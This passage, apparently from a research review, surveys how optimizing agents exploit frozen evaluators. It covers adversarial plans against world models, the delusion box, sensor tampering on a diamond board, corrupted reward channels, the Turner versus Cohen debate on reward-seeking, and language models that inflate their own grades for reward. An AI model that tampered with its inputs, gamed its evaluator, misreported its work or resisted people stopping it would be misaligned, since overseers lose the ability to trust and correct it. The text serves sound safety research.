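In a task called Wall, an agent must go through a door to reach another room. After 11 rounds of search, the plans solved 56% of the 148 problems. After 30 rounds they solved 39%, and after 60 they solved 28%, although the predicted cost kept falling. During the first 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 (52%) of them.

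Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none. Long searches are therefore often but not always harmful, so a developer would have to test each system.

The world model's own outputs were little help in identifying the bad plans. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance. In all but one of the adversarial Wall plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real video frame would be.

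Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, give a neat account of why a search can help at first and then stop helping. They write the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, $C_{\text{pred}} = C_{\text{true}} - \epsilon$. A planner that follows the gradient then moves in the direction

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla C_{\text{true}} + \nabla \epsilon.$$

Each search step moves partly toward a better plan and partly toward plans that the model overrates. Both effects were measured in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, at 720 points where the robot had to choose a plan. The first 10 steps of search reduced the true distance from the target from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the distance was slightly worse, at 23.4, while the model's optimism had nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

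### Prediction errors and evaluator errors

A plan can get an undeserved score in two ways. The world model may predict the wrong input, or the frozen module may misjudge the right one. Let $\hat o$ be the input that the world model predicts, $o$ the input that arrives once the agent has carried out the plan, and $s$ the state of the world at that point. With a reward $R$, the total error is

$$R(\hat o) - R^*(s) = \underbrace{R(\hat o) - R(o)}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{R(o) - R^*(s)}_{\text{evaluator error}}.$$

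The agent can measure the prediction error without outside help. It carries out the plan, scores the input it receives, and compares that score with the one it predicted. It can then train its world model on what happened.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how well this can work. They took a world model that predicts video of a robot arm and trained it on expert demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. They then gave it the recorded actions from 50 clips of the arm handling objects. The arm had failed in 20 of the clips, but the model predicted success in 11 of those. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including its failures, the model wrongly predicted success in only one. It became slightly worse at recognizing real successes, missing four of the 30 instead of two.

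Replanning helps for the same reason. An agent that checks the results after a few actions can abandon a plan that isn't working. Tian and colleagues found that agents solved 88% of the problems on Wall when they searched for only 10 rounds and were allowed a second plan.

An evaluator error doesn't show up as a failed prediction. If the robot predicts that its textured film will get an enormous score, plays the film and gets that score, its prediction was correct, so the world model has no error to learn from. Training the world model on more experience will make it better at predicting the frozen evaluator's scores, including the mistaken ones. A better world model therefore removes bad plans caused by its own prediction errors, but makes the evaluator's errors easier to exploit reliably.

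Evaluator errors also occur in simple systems that nobody has attacked. Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied a ball that must roll through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room (*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, 2026). To exclude prediction errors, they rendered a real image of the ball at every permitted position and calculated each image's distance from the goal image. Positions just across the wall from the goal often scored well because they looked similar to it, even though the ball would have to take a long route to reach the goal.

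A small network, trained without changing the encoder or the world model, adjusted the latent states before the planner compared them. It learned from the order of events in successful runs, on the assumption that later moments should usually have a lower cost than earlier ones. Success on 50 test cases rose from 54% to 98%. When the ball started in the opposite room, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a second maze, overall success rose from 82% to 96%.

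This repair depended on a signal from outside the cost function, namely whether the ball had reached the goal in the simulator. It also required changing the cost function, which a strictly immutable module would not allow. LeCun's argument that engineers can find and fix a badly designed cost is convincing for a ball and a doorway. But for the joy classifier, the only comparable signal is human judgment, and people would notice an error only if they looked at the right cases.

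### Retraining between rounds

One response is to retrain the evaluator periodically on people's judgments of the optimizer's latest outputs, so that it is frozen only within each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with small language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and the policy trained against reward models with only 70 million or 160 million parameters.

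With a single round, the policy's true score (the one from the simulated raters) rose at first, then collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score no longer collapsed and the gap between the two scores was much smaller, though some overoptimization remained. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds.

The details made a large difference:

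- The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size, was worse.
- Restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the same policy, it often failed to recover from what it had learned by exploiting an earlier reward model.

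Retraining thus improved results substantially in this experiment, but the conditions were favorable. The simulated raters were a fixed network, so they never tired or contradicted themselves, and their judgments counted as correct by definition. Some outputs that fool the reward model can also fool human raters, and retraining on the raters' answers would then preserve the error. Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment suggests that a correction can also come late. For a robot, each round of retraining means letting it exploit the reward model's current errors in the real world, which is acceptable only if those errors do little harm.

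### Ensembles and cross-checks

Another response is to use several evaluators and distrust any input on which they disagree, in the hope that an input that exploits an error in one evaluator will not exploit the same error in the others.

Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the reward models from all the rounds so far. With the 70-million-parameter models, this did no better than using the newest one alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging helped much more, and so did using the lowest score any of the models gave. By the fourth round, both methods did nearly as well as training one model on all the data.

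Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble of world models with several other repairs on the Wall problems:

| Repair | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five world models | 61% |
| Check the plan's actions against its predicted states | 76% |
| Correct the training data and retrain the world model | 82% |

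The last row points to the cause of the problem. The agent's positions were recorded incorrectly in the Wall data, so it appeared to move half as far as it did in the video. The world model passed its usual validation tests but underestimated how far each action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. An ensemble offers limited protection against this kind of fault, because networks trained on the same bad data may all make the same mistake.

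The check in the row above it is Tian and colleagues' own proposal. They trained a small network to infer the total movement between two successive latent states. The planner penalizes a plan if it contains large movements but its predicted states show only small ones. With a different search method and a different world model, the same check raised success on Wall from 56% to 94%. It did not help significantly where planners already rarely chose adversarial plans, and in one block-pushing test success fell from 67% to 52%.

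Pham and Bera check the goal instead of the actions. They trained a second network to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the latent state. A plan must then match the goal both in latent space and in these decoded quantities:

$$E(\mathbf a) = C(\mathbf a) + \lambda\, E_{\text{terminal}}(\mathbf a)$$

Neither term can be negative, so a low total requires both to be low. Across four tasks, the complete planner raised average success from 77.5% to 94.8%. It also used a learned first guess and a different search method, so not all of the gain is due to the second network.

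These cross-checks mostly catch prediction errors. The movement check compares a plan with its own predicted consequences, so it would pass a plan to make the textured film as long as the robot predicted the film correctly. Pham and Bera's second network tests the evaluation itself, but it needed thousands of training examples with recorded physical measurements, which don't exist for joy. The second network also takes the same predicted latent state as input as the original cost, so a single bad prediction could satisfy both.

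A better ensemble might combine evaluators that fail in different ways. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this for process reward models, because Skywork's model rewarded elaborate nonsense and Qwen's rewarded saying nothing. They did not test whether an optimizer could find outputs that both models would score highly.

### Stricter thresholds

When an evaluator only has to decide between success and failure, its designers can make it stricter. Guo and colleagues used a vision-language model to select successful attempts for training their robot. When the model simply answered yes or no, it approved 8 of the 18 failures in a sample of 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false approvals.

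Gumbsch and colleagues made their evaluator stricter by using a second vision-language model to rewrite the task description in its instructions, based on examples of the evaluator's mistakes. They kept a change only if it improved the evaluator's answers on a handful of expert demonstrations, and they gave false approvals a hundred times the weight of missed successes. For the can-moving task, the share of unfinished clips that the evaluator approved fell from 26.1% to zero, but it then missed 31.2% of the real successes.

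This was a good trade because a missed success slows learning, whereas a false approval teaches the wrong behavior. In simulation, robots that trained with the new instructions succeeded up to 40% more often. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, training with the new instructions worked about as well as training with a hand-built success detector. Some of the rewritten instructions were odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the evaluator perceived the scene. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that instructions tuned this closely to a network's quirks may stop working when the lighting or camera angle changes.

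Thresholds work best against borderline mistakes, where the evaluator is wrong but unsure. An optimizer that directly raises the score will also raise the evaluator's confidence. The mosaic was classified as a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, so a threshold of 0.8 would not have rejected it. No minimum score on the Llama-based reward model could reject the gibberish while accepting GPT-5's answers, because the gibberish scored higher.

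### Staying near the training data

The remaining option is to limit the optimizer's search to inputs or plans like those on which the networks were accurate. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off is meant to do this for language models.

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that planners can find inputs a frozen evaluator misjudges. At 300 points in the robot maze, they gave the same frozen world model eight candidate plans from each of several sources, executed every plan, and checked whether the model had picked the best of each eight. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The model succeeded 27.0% of the time with action sequences recorded in the training data, but only 12.0% of the time with plans from a long gradient search, which is no better than guessing.

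Few of the recorded sequences led toward the current goal, so Liu and colleagues trained a network on the recorded data to propose plans for a given starting point and goal. The world model picked the best of the network's proposals 22.0% of the time, and the plans it picked ended closer to the target than those from either of the other sources.

They then built a full planner on this principle. It generates a set of proposals, improves each with five short search steps while penalizing large departures from the original, and uses the frozen world model to choose among them. Success in the maze rose from 67.6% to 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the computation. Some optimization still helped. In a test with one world model, success was 84.0% with no search steps, 94.7% with two, and 90.7% with twenty.

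Simply limiting individual actions is less effective. Tian and colleagues found that restricting each action to the range in the training data helped on the Wall task but reduced success on two others. In one of these, moving a cube with a robot arm, 97% of the actions were already within that range. The adversarial plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the world model mispredicted, so the whole plan has to resemble the training data.

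Staying near the data also limits what an agent can achieve. A planner that proposes only the kinds of movement it has seen would be as unlikely to discover a good new way to help someone as to discover film editing. The joy classifier makes the problem worse, because almost any useful skill the robot acquired later would take it outside the situations that the raters judged. The robot's designers would have to decide how far from those situations to let it go.

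## What if the agent can control what the module observes?

An agent that can choose its own inputs can get an undeserved score with an ordinary one. The household robot had to discover textures that fooled its joy classifier, but if it could send any video down the camera cable, it could replay a recording of a happy evening. The classifier would score the recording as its designers intended, since the people in it really were happy. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this, because the failure would lie entirely in the observation function.

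Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyzed an agent in exactly this position. In their first model, nothing can modify the agent's code, but the agent can set its own inputs. (Their second model also exposes the code to changes, which is a question of self-modification.)

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, where the agent acts, and a delusion box, which sits between that environment and the agent's senses. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o_e$, and the agent receives

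$$o = d(a, o_e).$$

The action $a$ consists of an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and a program that the box runs on $o_e$. The initial program passes $o_e$ through unchanged, so the agent sees the world as it is. The agent can replace this program with any other, including one that leaves the picture unchanged and sets the reward to its maximum. Choosing the program amounts to changing $\theta_O$, while the agent's objective stays fixed.

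No real robot has such complete control over its senses, though one that could rewrite its camera's software would come close. Ring and Orseau also idealize the agents, basing them on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that considers every computable environment and could not run on any computer. Each agent picks the action with the highest expected future utility, but the four agents differ in what gives them utility and how they weight the future.

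| Agent | Source of utility |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, contained in each observation |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can |

### When a reward-seeker uses the box

The reward-seeking agent does not know at first whether a delusion box exists. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $\bar r$ be the reward per step that it expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least

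$$v_{\text{use}} > P(DB) \cdot 1.$$

Honest work earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so

$$v_{\text{honest}} < P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)).$$

The agent is therefore sure to use the box once $P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$, which rearranges to

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. So an agent that does well at its task must be more confident before it tampers.

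The agent would switch at these thresholds at the latest, and it might switch much earlier. The derivation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work would earn a perfect score in a world without a box. If honest work earned $\bar r$ in either world, the agent would need only $P(DB) > \bar r$, or 50% and 90% in the two examples. If a failed attempt also lost the agent no reward, any chance of success would be enough. In any case, an agent that has successfully set its own reward a few times will be nearly certain that the box exists. A high reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it unless that reward is the maximum.

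*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a matching result for an agent that knows it can tamper. (Wireheading commonly means manipulating one's own reward signal. Small language models that graded their own work for reward learned to inflate the grades.) The proof assumes that a fixed function computes a reward between 0 and 1 from observations, that one action always brings the observed reward to 1, and that no honest action has an expected reward above $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. An optimal agent then tampers in every state, however heavily it discounts the future. A single honest step loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in expected reward, and the agent can never make up the loss because tampering already earns the maximum at every later step.

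When the task yields high reward, this gap is small, so a modest penalty for tampering can close it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) calculates the best policy in small gridworlds with a bounded reward and an action that tampers with the signal. At two settings, tampering improved the best achievable value by only 0.012 and 0.048. The best policy tampered once or twice and still reached the goal, and a penalty of slightly more than 0.011 or 0.035 per use made it stop. But the agent has to receive any such penalty through a channel it can't manipulate. A robot that can fake its happiness score might also be able to fake the gauge that measures the energy it uses to do so.

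Without a cap on the reward, an agent can have an enormous incentive to manipulate its inputs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like these, includes a tile that alters the agent's sensors so that every reward becomes about $10^{16}$. If honest work earned 10 points per step and a failed attempt to reach the tile earned nothing, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would give the attempt a far higher expected reward. Designers who freeze an objective should at least cap its reward.

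### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because it recognizes its goal only through its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the box can produce convincing evidence of success in three steps, while actually reaching the goal takes ten. Using the box is worth about $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-3}$, where $P(DB)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and actually reaching the goal is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore use the box if $P(DB)$ is greater than $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. Harder goals make tampering more attractive, because they take longer to reach but the fake evidence takes no longer to produce.

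The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations predictable, since a stream of zeros is much easier to predict than a household. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the probability that the agent had assigned to the possible environments, so learning an environment with prior probability $\rho$ takes roughly $\log_2(1/\rho)$ mistakes. Suppose that environments with a delusion box have a combined prior probability of $2^{-10}$, and the true environment has a prior of $2^{-1000}$. The agent will need only about 10 mistakes to become convinced that it has a box, but about 1,000 to learn the true environment. Once convinced, it can program the box to show a constant signal and avoid the other 990 mistakes.

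The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the delusion box because it aims to reduce the total probability of the environments consistent with what it has seen. The output of a program it wrote itself can't help, because every environment with a delusion box would have produced the same output. With the same numbers as before, an agent that relied on the box could never get this total below $2^{-10}$. By observing the inner environment, it can keep eliminating possibilities until the total approaches $2^{-1000}$. A program in the box can supply reward, evidence of success and predictability, but not information about the world outside.

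Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeker, which already knows how its environment works, will not use the box consistently, though this does not rule out occasional use. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present these results as arguments, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that they are not complete proofs.

Knowledge-seeking agents are also vulnerable to randomness. If the box could generate random observations, a knowledge-seeker might choose it after all, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), because the agent could never predict what came next. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise in the ordinary environment also distracts an agent that seeks unpredictable observations. A later variant is meant to avoid this by seeking information about which environment it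 is in, which noise does not provide.

Even a flawless knowledge-seeker would be a poor household robot, because it would have no reason to care whether anyone was happy. *Model-based Utility Functions* makes the more general objection that designers need a remedy that works for agents with many different purposes. LeCun's list of intrinsic costs includes curiosity, but the other drives on the list would still give the robot a reason to tamper.

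### Diamonds taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues put a simple delusion box on their rocks-and-diamonds board. In this version, the agent and its reward function get a view of only four cells, above and to the right of the agent. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. When the agent steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four visible cells and moves with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A fifth fake diamond would make all of them disappear.

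The board has one real diamond, so honest work can earn 1 point per step. An agent that fills its view with fake diamonds and then looks at the goal area can earn up to 4. The intended reward for this is 0, because the goal area contains no real diamond.

The agent can push the real diamond into the goal area in two moves. Suppose that collecting four pictures and walking to the goal area takes 20. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the observed rewards are roughly

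$$\text{honest: } T - 2 \qquad\qquad \text{tampered: } 4(T - 20).$$

Tampering and honest behavior both earn 24 points in a 26-step episode, and tampering earns more in any longer one. Over 100 steps, tampering earns 320 points and honest behavior earns 98. Once the fake diamonds fill the view, pushing the real one into place would add nothing to the count.

Everitt and colleagues trace the incentive with a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow means that one variable can affect another. The agent's first action $A_1$ can affect its next reward $R_2$ along two paths:

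$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

On the first path, the agent moves the real diamond, which changes the state $S_2$, the image $O_2$ and finally the reward. On the second, stepping on the tile changes the observation function's parameter $\Theta^O_2$. This changes the image, whose contents the reward function counts. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 6 that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with these inputs, meaning that tampering can help it get reward.

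The word "may" is necessary because a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. If no path leads from an action through the observation function to the reward, the agent gains nothing by tampering. If a path exists, tampering might still gain it nothing. For example, the tile might only add fake rocks, which this reward function ignores. On this board, comparing 320 points with 98 shows that the agent does have an incentive to tamper.

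Freezing the objective module fixes how $O_2$ determines $R_2$. The honest path and the tampering path both go through that step, so it can't block tampering without also blocking the honest path. To block only tampering, designers would have to prevent the agent's actions from affecting $\Theta^O_2$.

The designers might hope to freeze the observation function as well, perhaps by sealing the camera in a tamper-proof case. This would protect the cable and the software, but the agent could still put something in front of the case. The designers could instead have the agent judge each plan by how its results *would* look through an untampered camera. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the relationship between the world and the image is usually very complex and outside the designers' control. The designers therefore have no program for it to give the agent.

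### Sharing a camera with the module

Tape on the lens also hinders an agent that needs the camera to find its way. A clear image at one step helps it choose a better action, which can earn more reward at the next. Everitt and colleagues note that this gives an agent some reason to keep its observations informative when the reward function uses the same ones. If the agent and the reward function have separate observations, this reason disappears and the net incentive to tamper becomes stronger.

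Suppose that the household robot earns 0.6 per step without tampering and could raise its joy score to 1 by taping a photograph over its only camera. It would then bump into furniture, and its damage sensors, which the photograph doesn't affect, would subtract 0.5. Tampering would leave it with 0.5 per step, so it would do better to leave the camera alone. But if the classifier has its own camera on the ceiling, the robot can cover that one, still see where it is going, and collect the full 1 per step.

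Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same way. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the real world. The reward-seeker needs to alter only the reward signal, so it can still observe the world and plan while it tampers.

LeCun's design includes both shared and separate inputs. A joy classifier that reads the same latent state as the planner shares its input with the rest of the agent, but a battery gauge is a separate channel. Designers might also give the classifier its own frozen encoder so that ordinary training of the main encoder doesn't change what the classifier receives. Tape on the lens would still block the camera input to both the classifier and the planner, but altering the classifier's copy of the data after the split would affect only the classifier.

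Sharing observations offers limited protection, because the agent needs the information only while it is using it. A robot could find a safe corner and then cover its camera. On the diamond board, an agent that remembers the layout can walk to the goal area with its view full of fake diamonds.

A separate sensor is the worst arrangement if the agent can reach it, but may still be the better choice otherwise. For example, a ceiling camera behind thick glass, on a network that the robot can't access, increases the incentive to tamper but greatly reduces the opportunity.

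### Could the agent learn which readings to trust?

The agents that use the box try to maximize the observed reward. An agent could instead treat that reward as evidence about the reward its designers intended, and disregard readings it believes are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether this is possible.

Their model gives each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$ that converts it into the observed reward:

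$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described the delusion box as a function attached to each state. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the feedback is secure. *REALab* (2020) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic for agents that can interfere with whatever produces the feedback.

One of the examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. Both of these worlds would produce those readings:

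| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world A the shower reading is wrong, and in world B the kitchen reading is wrong. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it has to follow the same strategy in both. If it stays in the kitchen, it loses nothing in world A but 0.8 per step in world B. If it stays in the shower, the losses are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.4 per step in each world, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

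The same construction works for any number of states. Replace every true reward $r$ with $1 - r$ and adjust the corruption so that the observations stay the same. Whatever the agent does for $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so success in one means failure in the other. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use this to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

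Here $\text{Reg}(\pi)$ is a policy's worst-case regret, the largest amount of true reward it could lose compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. Even the best policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

The theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since under this assumption the observed reward has no fixed connection to the true one. Designers usually know more than that, for instance that water damages electronics. The theorem shows that such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the rewards.

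It also has to be fairly specific, because a limit on the amount of corruption is not enough. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an adversary that can replace only a fraction of the rewards. It constructs two problems with different true average rewards whose observed rewards look identical after the replacement, so a learner can't tell them apart however much data it collects.

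Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a harsher result for an agent that tries to maximize the true reward. They assume the agent can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are common, and few states are corrupt. Even then, two corrupt states out of ten are enough for an average regret of 0.9 per step, when the most any policy can earn is 1. After trying every state, the agent settles in the one whose reading, given its prior beliefs, suggests the highest true reward. In the worst case, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest reading has the highest true reward. The agent stays in the state it chose forever because no observation would reveal its mistake.

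### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

The underlying problem is that the agent can learn about a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, a robot that can measure the shower's reward only while standing there will never get an accurate reading. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another.

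Suppose the robot can get feedback about showering from three places. In the shower the reading is 1, but people in the kitchen and the hallway both say the true value is 0. If at most one place corrupts the feedback, it must be the shower. With only the shower and the kitchen to compare, the robot would know that one of them was wrong but not which.

Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can get feedback about that state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, the majority is always right because at most $q$ states can give wrong feedback. If every state meets one of these two conditions, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

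The guarantee may take a very long time to take effect. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has collected every piece of feedback from every state. For a world with 100 states, four actions and journeys of up to 10 steps, the bound is more than $10^{19}$ steps. A sensible agent would be much faster, but if it had to visit every state, it would visit some that its designers would prefer it to avoid.

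Sources of feedback differ in how well they meet the condition:

- Ordinary rewards meet it only if there is no corruption at all, since each state reports only on itself.
- Watching people act is somewhat better, but their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby outcomes. In one constructed example, an agent always misreads a person's action in a certain state, concludes that the person likes it there and stays, and it gets no evidence from anywhere else to correct this.
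- Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere.
- People can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, where its designers have made sure that nothing corrupts the feedback.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest. They compare this to how people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

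This escape does not automatically help a frozen module. The theorem concerns an agent that tries to learn the true reward, but LeCun's planner minimizes whatever the cost module computes. Extra evidence would help only if the module itself received it. For example, a builder could freeze a module that takes the median of five independent readings. The robot would then have to corrupt three of them to control the score.

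The limit of $q$ corrupt states is also an assumption about the world, and an agent that benefits from corruption might make it false. If all five readings pass through the same computer, the robot could corrupt them all by breaking into it. The readings have to reach the module through separate channels, and at least some have to come from places that the robot can't influence. People are difficult to protect from the robot's influence. If it kept the household drugged and grateful, its members might give the same positive answers in the laboratory as at home.

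## Do learning systems in fact tamper with their own inputs?

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box because it is defined to maximize the reward it observes. But engineers usually train real agents by adjusting a neural network's weights so that behavior that earned reward becomes more likely. The resulting agent may or may not pursue reward. If it doesn't, it might ignore an easy opportunity to tamper with its inputs.

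### Why an agent trained on reward might not seek it

The best-known argument that learning systems need not tamper with their reward is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot to put away trash, pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so training hasn't strengthened them. When the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting away trash.

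Turner argues that training agents to collect a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim at reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in sight, an agent that heads for red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most of them pursue other things. The CoinRun agents that learned to run right instead of collecting coins also fit this account.

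Most people who have never taken heroin don't seek it out, even if they believe it would feel wonderful, because their habits and plans grew out of other rewards. A household robot that has never covered its camera might ignore the possibility for the same reason. But this protection can disappear quickly, since someone who tries heroin may soon want more. Turner accepts that an agent that presses its reward button by chance early in training may become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

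How reassuring this is depends on how the agent works. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to training methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without a model of the world. Some other methods do produce agents that seek out reward wherever it is. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes those values back to the states that lead there. In Turner's example, a person who learned this way would end up traveling across the world for cocaine.

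The argument also doesn't apply to LeCun's planner, which searches for actions whose predicted results have a low cost and so needs no history of successful tampering. If it considers covering the lens and its world model predicts a low cost from the cost module, it will choose that plan. Inexperience could protect only the critic and the policy, which learn from past experience, in the way that it keeps most people away from heroin.

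Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore consider from the start what its grader will check. If that helps it score well, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit. Turner acknowledged not having analyzed the effect of this earlier training.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

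*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its inputs. In the paper's example, an agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward.

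From what the agent has seen so far, its reward may depend on either the number on the magic box or the number in front of the camera. The agent could test which by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera. The reward would rise to 1, because the camera reads the card. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself was the goal. The magic box is a better evaluator than any module an engineer could freeze, but its accuracy doesn't help once the agent has learned that it can raise its reward with a card.

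The argument depends on several assumptions, which Cohen discusses in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The agent must plan far ahead and do something like forming and testing hypotheses. It must not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis its designers prefer. It must also have some way to take control of its reward and be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

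Cohen also replies to Turner that an agent placed in one new video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with whatever it observes. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Cohen considers evolution a slow optimizer that learns only from real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a good model of the world could try out a policy in situations that had never occurred.

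The video game argument is convincing for an agent that keeps learning its goal from a live signal. It is weaker for a policy that developers have finished training, since the policy no longer receives a reward to investigate. The CoinRun agents also became skilled without testing what their reward depended on. Cohen predicts that more advanced future agents would overcome this kind of failure.

Cohen and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system might simply try to win at chess, and Turner accepts that an agent that stumbles on its reward button might return to it. They disagree mainly about whether very capable agents will investigate where their reward comes from.

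### Language models that grade their own work

An agent doesn't have to investigate anything if tampering is one of the first things it tries. Africa and Ting set up a simple case in which a language model writes an answer $y$, then gives it a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and receives $g$ as its reward. The rule that turns grades into rewards stays fixed throughout.

Their lemma about agents that can tamper applies directly, so the model loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in reward for each honest grade, where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the highest average reward for honest work. If $r_{\text{task}}$ is 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8 per honest grade.

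Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

The experiment had three conditions. In the Control condition, the model only answered, and an external check of its answer set the reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded itself, but the external check still set the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the model's grade set the reward.

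The effect was largest on summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20, so training on its own grades left Llama worse at the task as well as overconfident. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

Removing the link between grades and reward reduced the models' grade inflation on summaries but didn't eliminate it. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. The link therefore explains roughly 40% of the inflation, and the rest was overconfidence that brought no reward. On arithmetic and movie reviews, where right answers are clear, the models in the Honest condition showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

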